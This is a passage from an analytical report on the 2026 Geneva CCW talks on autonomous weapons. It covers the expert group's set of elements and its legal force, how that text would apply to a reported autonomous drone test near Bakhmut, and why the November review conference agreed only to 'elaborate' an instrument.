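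The paragraphs on accountability start from the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The December version required states to ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. The chair later shortened the rule on investigations to avoid interfering in what he called internal matters. This gives states more freedom in how they investigate their own soldiers.

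### What the compromise cost

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs to reach consensus. But deletions continued to the end. On Thursday morning the set of elements ended at paragraph 47, and the recommendations followed. By Friday evening Turkey's delegate was citing paragraph 46 as part of the recommendations, so the group must have removed or merged at least two more paragraphs.

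The text also lost the December draft's statement that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The chair removed the reference to technology because some rules concern only specific weapons. His reason is technically correct, and the law still applies to autonomous weapons without the phrase. But the phrase would have been a convenient answer to anyone who claims that no law covers new weapons.

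Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The chair called the report "a monumental result". Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, so its agreement to any text with prohibitions was an achievement, though it probably accepted them because they add so little.

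### What legal force does it have?

Turkey set out the narrowest reading of the text shortly before the adoption. Its delegate said that the set of elements does not create or change legal obligations, and that the word "must" only reflects obligations each state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want its consent treated as an admission that the Protocol's rules bind it as customary law. It accepted the text as a "technical reference" and opposed using it as the basis for a treaty.

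One government cannot decide for the others what a consensus document means, but nobody seems to have disputed that this one was not meant to make new law. France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one, and Portugal said that they were not developing new international law. The report's two recommendations are that the review conference in November endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and that it decide by consensus how the group's work might continue.

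The main disagreement is over what the text proves about existing law. When courts decide whether a customary rule exists, they can consider what states have jointly declared. Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations are already customary, and that weapons reviews are an emerging standard that the text could help develop. Turkey's statement makes that argument harder to use against Turkey, but a lawyer could still use the text against a state that made no such statement.

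This dispute hardly affects the test near Bakhmut. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so any Protocol rule restated with "must" already bound the unit. The measures under "should" did not bind it, and the group adopted them at least two years after the test.

### The text applied to the test

The table shows how the text would have applied if it had been in force at the time. It uses the adopted description of an autonomous weapon and, for the other provisions, the chair's drafts of December and July.

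| Provision | The test as Kokhanovskyy described it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an autonomous weapon | The drones' software chose the targets, and nobody could intervene | Covered |
| No weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise unlawful | Armies could use such drones lawfully in some places | Probably no conflict |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | The unit chose a section of the front; what it knew about the software is unknown | Depends on unknown facts |
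| No attacks directed at civilians | The inspection found soldiers and a truck | No sign of a conflict |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | Ten drones in a chosen area, with no known time limit or restriction on targets | Partly met |
| No significant changes to the mission by the system itself | Nobody has reported that the software learned in flight | Probably met |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | The operators had no link; nobody has mentioned a self-destruct device | Unknown |
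| Legal review and realistic testing | Nobody has published either | Unknown |
| Traceable operation | The drones sent back no video, and no logs are known | Probably not met |

The first row is the clearest case. Each quadcopter carried a weapon, a camera and its own software, so Sari's doubts about networks do not apply. Ukraine could argue that the exception applies because the soldiers holding that section of the front were a specific group of targets. This might work if the unit had watched a particular squad and its truck and sent the drones after them. But the drones would also have attacked anyone else there, and "everything it sees" is an even broader category than "enemy soldiers". The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case, because its operators had chosen one petrol station and left the software to choose only the object within it. Russia could call the tanks there a specific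 group. On the chair's explanation, the answer would depend on whether the operators had identified those tanks themselves or had only given the software a type of object to look for.

The test is more likely to have violated the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit than any other prohibition. The unit could have complied if it had tried the software beforehand, kept watching the sector and set a short time limit. But a commander who expects a weapon to kill everyone in an area has anticipated its effects without limiting them to people he may lawfully attack.

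Ukraine's position on testing at the Geneva talks would be awkward for the unit. Its delegate wanted simulations that reproduce the real circumstances of use, so that reviewers can check whether a weapon complies with the law. A first trial with live explosives against real soldiers also reproduces those circumstances, but the check then comes too late to protect anyone the drones should have spared.

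The lack of records is the most likely conflict with the July draft, because the explosions probably destroyed any video or log that could show why a drone attacked a particular man. The unit could have tried to preserve some evidence, for instance by having a drone send a few still pictures before it struck, if the jamming allowed. Without records, the investigations that the December draft required would also be hard to carry out, because the unit might never have learned that there was anything to investigate.

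## Why did treaty negotiations not begin in November 2026?

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what would follow. Most of the governments wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Early on Saturday 21 November, hours after it was due to close, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The promise of a binding text had already been removed by then, which Russia and at least one other government had wanted.

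### The rival proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal in October. It gave an expert group three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, to negotiate a protocol, and required a draft by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal named no prohibitions of its own and left the negotiators to build on the September set of elements. Løvold's newsletter is the most detailed public account of the talks, but it comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

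On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a slower version. His draft set aside 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol due in 2028 (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Negotiators would have had only five more days than under the first plan, but hesitant governments would have had an extra year to decide. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the conference week.

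The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to an NPR report cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Review conferences normally take place every five years, so this would have delayed the main decision until about 2031. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in earlier treaty campaigns, dismissed the idea and told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026).

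Russia does not seem to have proposed its own mandate. Like the United States, it had previously favoured open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

### The dispute over observers

Observers such as the European Union have long been allowed to speak at CCW meetings. The day before the conference, diplomats expected Russia to object to this practice (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Russia did object, and the dispute disrupted the opening day (Arete News, 2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*). Russia blocked the agenda and kept the observers out. The other delegations continued in informal meetings, where they could discuss a text but not formally adopt one.

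Russia had used the same method before. According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia refused in November 2024 to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the parties held their whole annual meeting informally. Reaching Critical Will reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

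These disputes matter because the CCW needs consensus on its agenda and procedure as well as on its treaties. One objection can block any of these decisions, so a state can delay a proposal by disputing who may attend, without arguing against the proposal itself.

The same rule helps explain why the convention has produced so little. Its most recent protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions. The last protocols restricting weapons themselves date from 1995 and 1996.

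Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately using up time and was not negotiating in good faith. Most of these diplomats probably wanted a treaty, and Russia does not appear to have responded publicly. The exclusions also angered countries outside the convention. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, which signed the convention in 1981 but has never ratified it, shouted at the conference chair.

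### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By Thursday evening, all of Schialer's main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Løvold's account describes how the text changed after that.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
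| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

The 2:00 version no longer required any of the text to be binding. A government that opposed a treaty could have accepted this version and argued for a political declaration later. Russia still refused, reportedly because it objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other delegations removed both terms. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, or it may have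 been a bargaining tactic, since other delegations cannot persuade a diplomat who has no instructions to agree.

Resistance from several governments, including the United States, removed the commitment to a protocol from the text, and Russia then removed what was left of a mandate to negotiate. The Guardian's sources similarly said that the US delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Løvold's headline blames the United States and Russia equally, which is a fair description of what they wanted but a less fair one of the final hours. If Russia had given way at 2:00, negotiations would probably have begun, though not necessarily on a treaty.

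The majority also had more to lose than Russia if the conference failed. Without a decision, the expert group's work on autonomous weapons would have stopped, which Russia could have accepted. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. But Russia also had a reason to let the talks continue. As long as they stay in the CCW, Russia keeps its veto, and governments have less reason to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

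### Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine

The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the countries that resisted a new law and favoured a non-binding agreement. In Politico's more specific account, relayed by Stanciuc, two EU diplomats named Britain, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as opponents of binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

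Both accounts therefore agree about Britain. France stood between the two camps, and for part of Friday night the draft followed almost exactly the formula France had asked for. Germany's phrase leaves the legal form open, so Germany could later accept a treaty without contradicting itself. France and Germany had helped develop the two-tier approach in a 2022 joint paper, which suggests that in November they hesitated more over the legal form than over prohibiting some of the weapons.

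Public opinion does not explain Britain's position. In an October survey cited by Løvold, 94% of respondents in Britain favoured controlling AI weapons through an international treaty. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, carried out the survey with the polling company Dynata. The question may have encouraged agreement, since few people would say they oppose controlling weapons.

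According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, Ukraine was among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. It is unclear which Ukraine expressed. Either would fit its conduct in September, when its delegate questioned the details of the draft but argued for firm rules on reviews and investigations.

China and Iran were on the same list, which shows that the word "protocol" is a poor guide to content. In 2022 China proposed banning only autonomous weapons that met all of several criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can expand their own abilities by learning. Nobody could stop the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut once they began to search, but there is no report that their software learned in flight, so a protocol based on China's definition would probably not have covered them.

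The US delegation told the conference that Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had that week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The remark was notable because the US government had rejected the term "human control" in March, but the United States was no more willing to accept a binding treaty. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

### What the mandate leaves open

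Negotiators announced the agreement at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to NPR. An expert group will report in 2028. The Guardian gave no date for the group's next meeting.

A UN mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. That mandate specified a convention, however, while the November mandate specifies only an "instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a mixture of the two. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported that whether the instrument will be legally binding depends on the expert group's recommendation.

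In 2021 the parties told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). The 2023 mandate asked it to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (UN, 2025). The group must now write the instrument itself, which is progress. But the mandate no longer contains the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", so nothing in it requires the instrument to prohibit anything.

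The words "by consensus" also give opponents more than one chance to stop a binding text. Russia or the United States can block the expert group from recommending a protocol. If the group does recommend one, either can still object when the parties meet to adopt it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, which went further than Nakamitsu and called the result a significant step forward in humanitarian disarmament.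 Switzerland had an interest in describing the conference as a success because its ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided over it.

The ICRC regretted the outcome. Before the talks it had asked for binding rules within a year, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the week, warned states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the result a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, argued that the delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology. Before the conference, the coalition had described a mandate without a specified outcome as a waste of resources that states should reject. The parties, including the campaign's government allies, agreed to such a mandate.

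Nakamitsu's description is closer to the text than either the Swiss praise or the claim that nothing happened. Unlike in 2021, states now have a deadline and an assignment to write something, but they have not agreed to create law.

### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists quoted several figures for the support behind a treaty, and the figures measure different things.

| Number of states | What they supported | Who counted |
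|---|---|---|
| 76, including 70 CCW parties | Negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text | Automated Decision Research, 4 September |
| 98 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots, midway through the conference |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument in general | Automated Decision Research, since its monitoring began |
| 163 | A call for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Vote in a General Assembly committee, 29 October |

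The narrowest figure is the 70 parties, which make up about 55% of the CCW's 128 members. They endorsed versions of the text from between May 2025 and the start of the last session, before the final cuts, so they do not necessarily support the weaker set of elements that the group adopted. Automated Decision Research also notes that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a binding instrument, although they were ready to start negotiating.

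Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is the best guide to opinion at the Geneva conference because it dates from the conference. If all 98 states were parties to the CCW, they would be about three-quarters of its members. The figure may include governments that were only open to a binding protocol, since the Guardian grouped "support" and "willingness" together. The total of 130 is larger partly because it includes statements made over several years and statements by states that do not belong to the CCW.

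On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The 163 votes are the largest figure but the weakest evidence of support for a treaty. The passage calling for negotiations mentions an "instrument", not a treaty or a protocol, so governments that preferred a non-binding text could vote for it. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine did not vote against it. The resolution is also only a recommendation, which the CCW does not have to follow.

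A simple count also does not show how much each government cares. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March session, where Russia spoke the most. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Support was therefore lower among these countries than the total of 130 suggests.

### Did delegates mention the drones in Ukraine?

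None of the main accounts of the conference reports that a delegate cited Kokhanovskyy's test or the Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia. Brazil's delegate came closest, telling the conference on Wednesday that autonomous weapons "are already in use and being further developed", but did not name a country or an attack in the words the Guardian quoted.

Campaigners were more direct. In August, Stop Killer Robots had told governments in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons, "for example in Ukraine". In October, Løvold linked the seven-country proposal to the New York Times report on the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. After the talks failed, campaigners again said that armies had tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

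Delegates could have mentioned either case behind closed doors, where they did much of the bargaining, but they had reasons not to. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and a country that wanted Ukraine's support for a protocol would gain little by accusing it of using the weapons first. The Zaporizhzhia strike was a more useful example because it killed civilians, but raising it would have meant accusing Russia in a meeting where its consent was necessary. The two cases probably added to the sense of urgency, but there is no evidence that they changed any government's position.

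### Could states negotiate a treaty elsewhere?

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue one outside the CCW. Campaigners had reached a similar view after the previous review conference failed in 2021. According to Amnesty International UK, they compared the deadlock with the origins of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

Article 8 of the CCW offers a partial way around the veto. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN secretary-general, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 parties, the secretary-general convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate in September would be enough if they were still willing despite Russia's open opposition. But Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same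 manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could attend the conference and argue that it could still veto the protocol's adoption.

A separate treaty would avoid this problem. The 1996 CCW protocol on landmines restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, which they adopted in September 1997. Cluster munitions are an even closer parallel to November 2026. At a CCW review conference in November 2006, the parties could not agree to negotiate a ban and settled for more expert discussions. Norway announced its own process, which first met in Oslo in February 2007 and produced a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, after the 15 months that Docherty mentioned.

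The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. The mine ban still had a large effect. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty hope it would stigmatize those weapons in the same way, making them harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

Stigma has not kept cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines out of the war in Ukraine. Russia has used both, and the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine from 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024. Swissinfo listed the recent withdrawals from the mine ban among the setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Mines were also easier for rich armies to give up than autonomous drones would be, because those armies had other ways to defend a position. Autonomous drones are becoming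 more useful every year, especially where jamming cuts the link to a pilot.

Fewer major military powers might join this time. Britain, France and Germany belong to both earlier treaties but hesitated over a binding text in November 2026. One possible reason is that a treaty on autonomous weapons could, like the earlier two, forbid members to help anyone else use the banned weapons. That rule could stop European governments from paying for some of the drones that Ukraine is developing.

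States could also take the matter to the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, mentions the Assembly and regional forums as alternatives to the CCW. The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted this way. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined. The 163 votes in October 2026 suggest that a majority in the Assembly is possible, but they were for a request that the CCW negotiate, and some of those states would probably not vote to bypass it.

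The strongest reason to leave the CCW is that negotiators who did not need Russia's consent could include the ban on weapons that target people, which the set of elements lacks. Such a treaty would not stop Russian drones from attacking Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine might stay out as well. It would mainly bind countries that do not yet have these weapons, and their suppliers.

The new mandate gives undecided governments a reason to wait for the expert group's report in 2028, but it does not prevent any government from starting treaty negotiations earlier. In 2006 the CCW had also just agreed to further talks on cluster munitions, and Norway launched a separate treaty process without waiting for them. The CCW talks continued alongside the resulting treaty until 2011, when they ended without a protocol.
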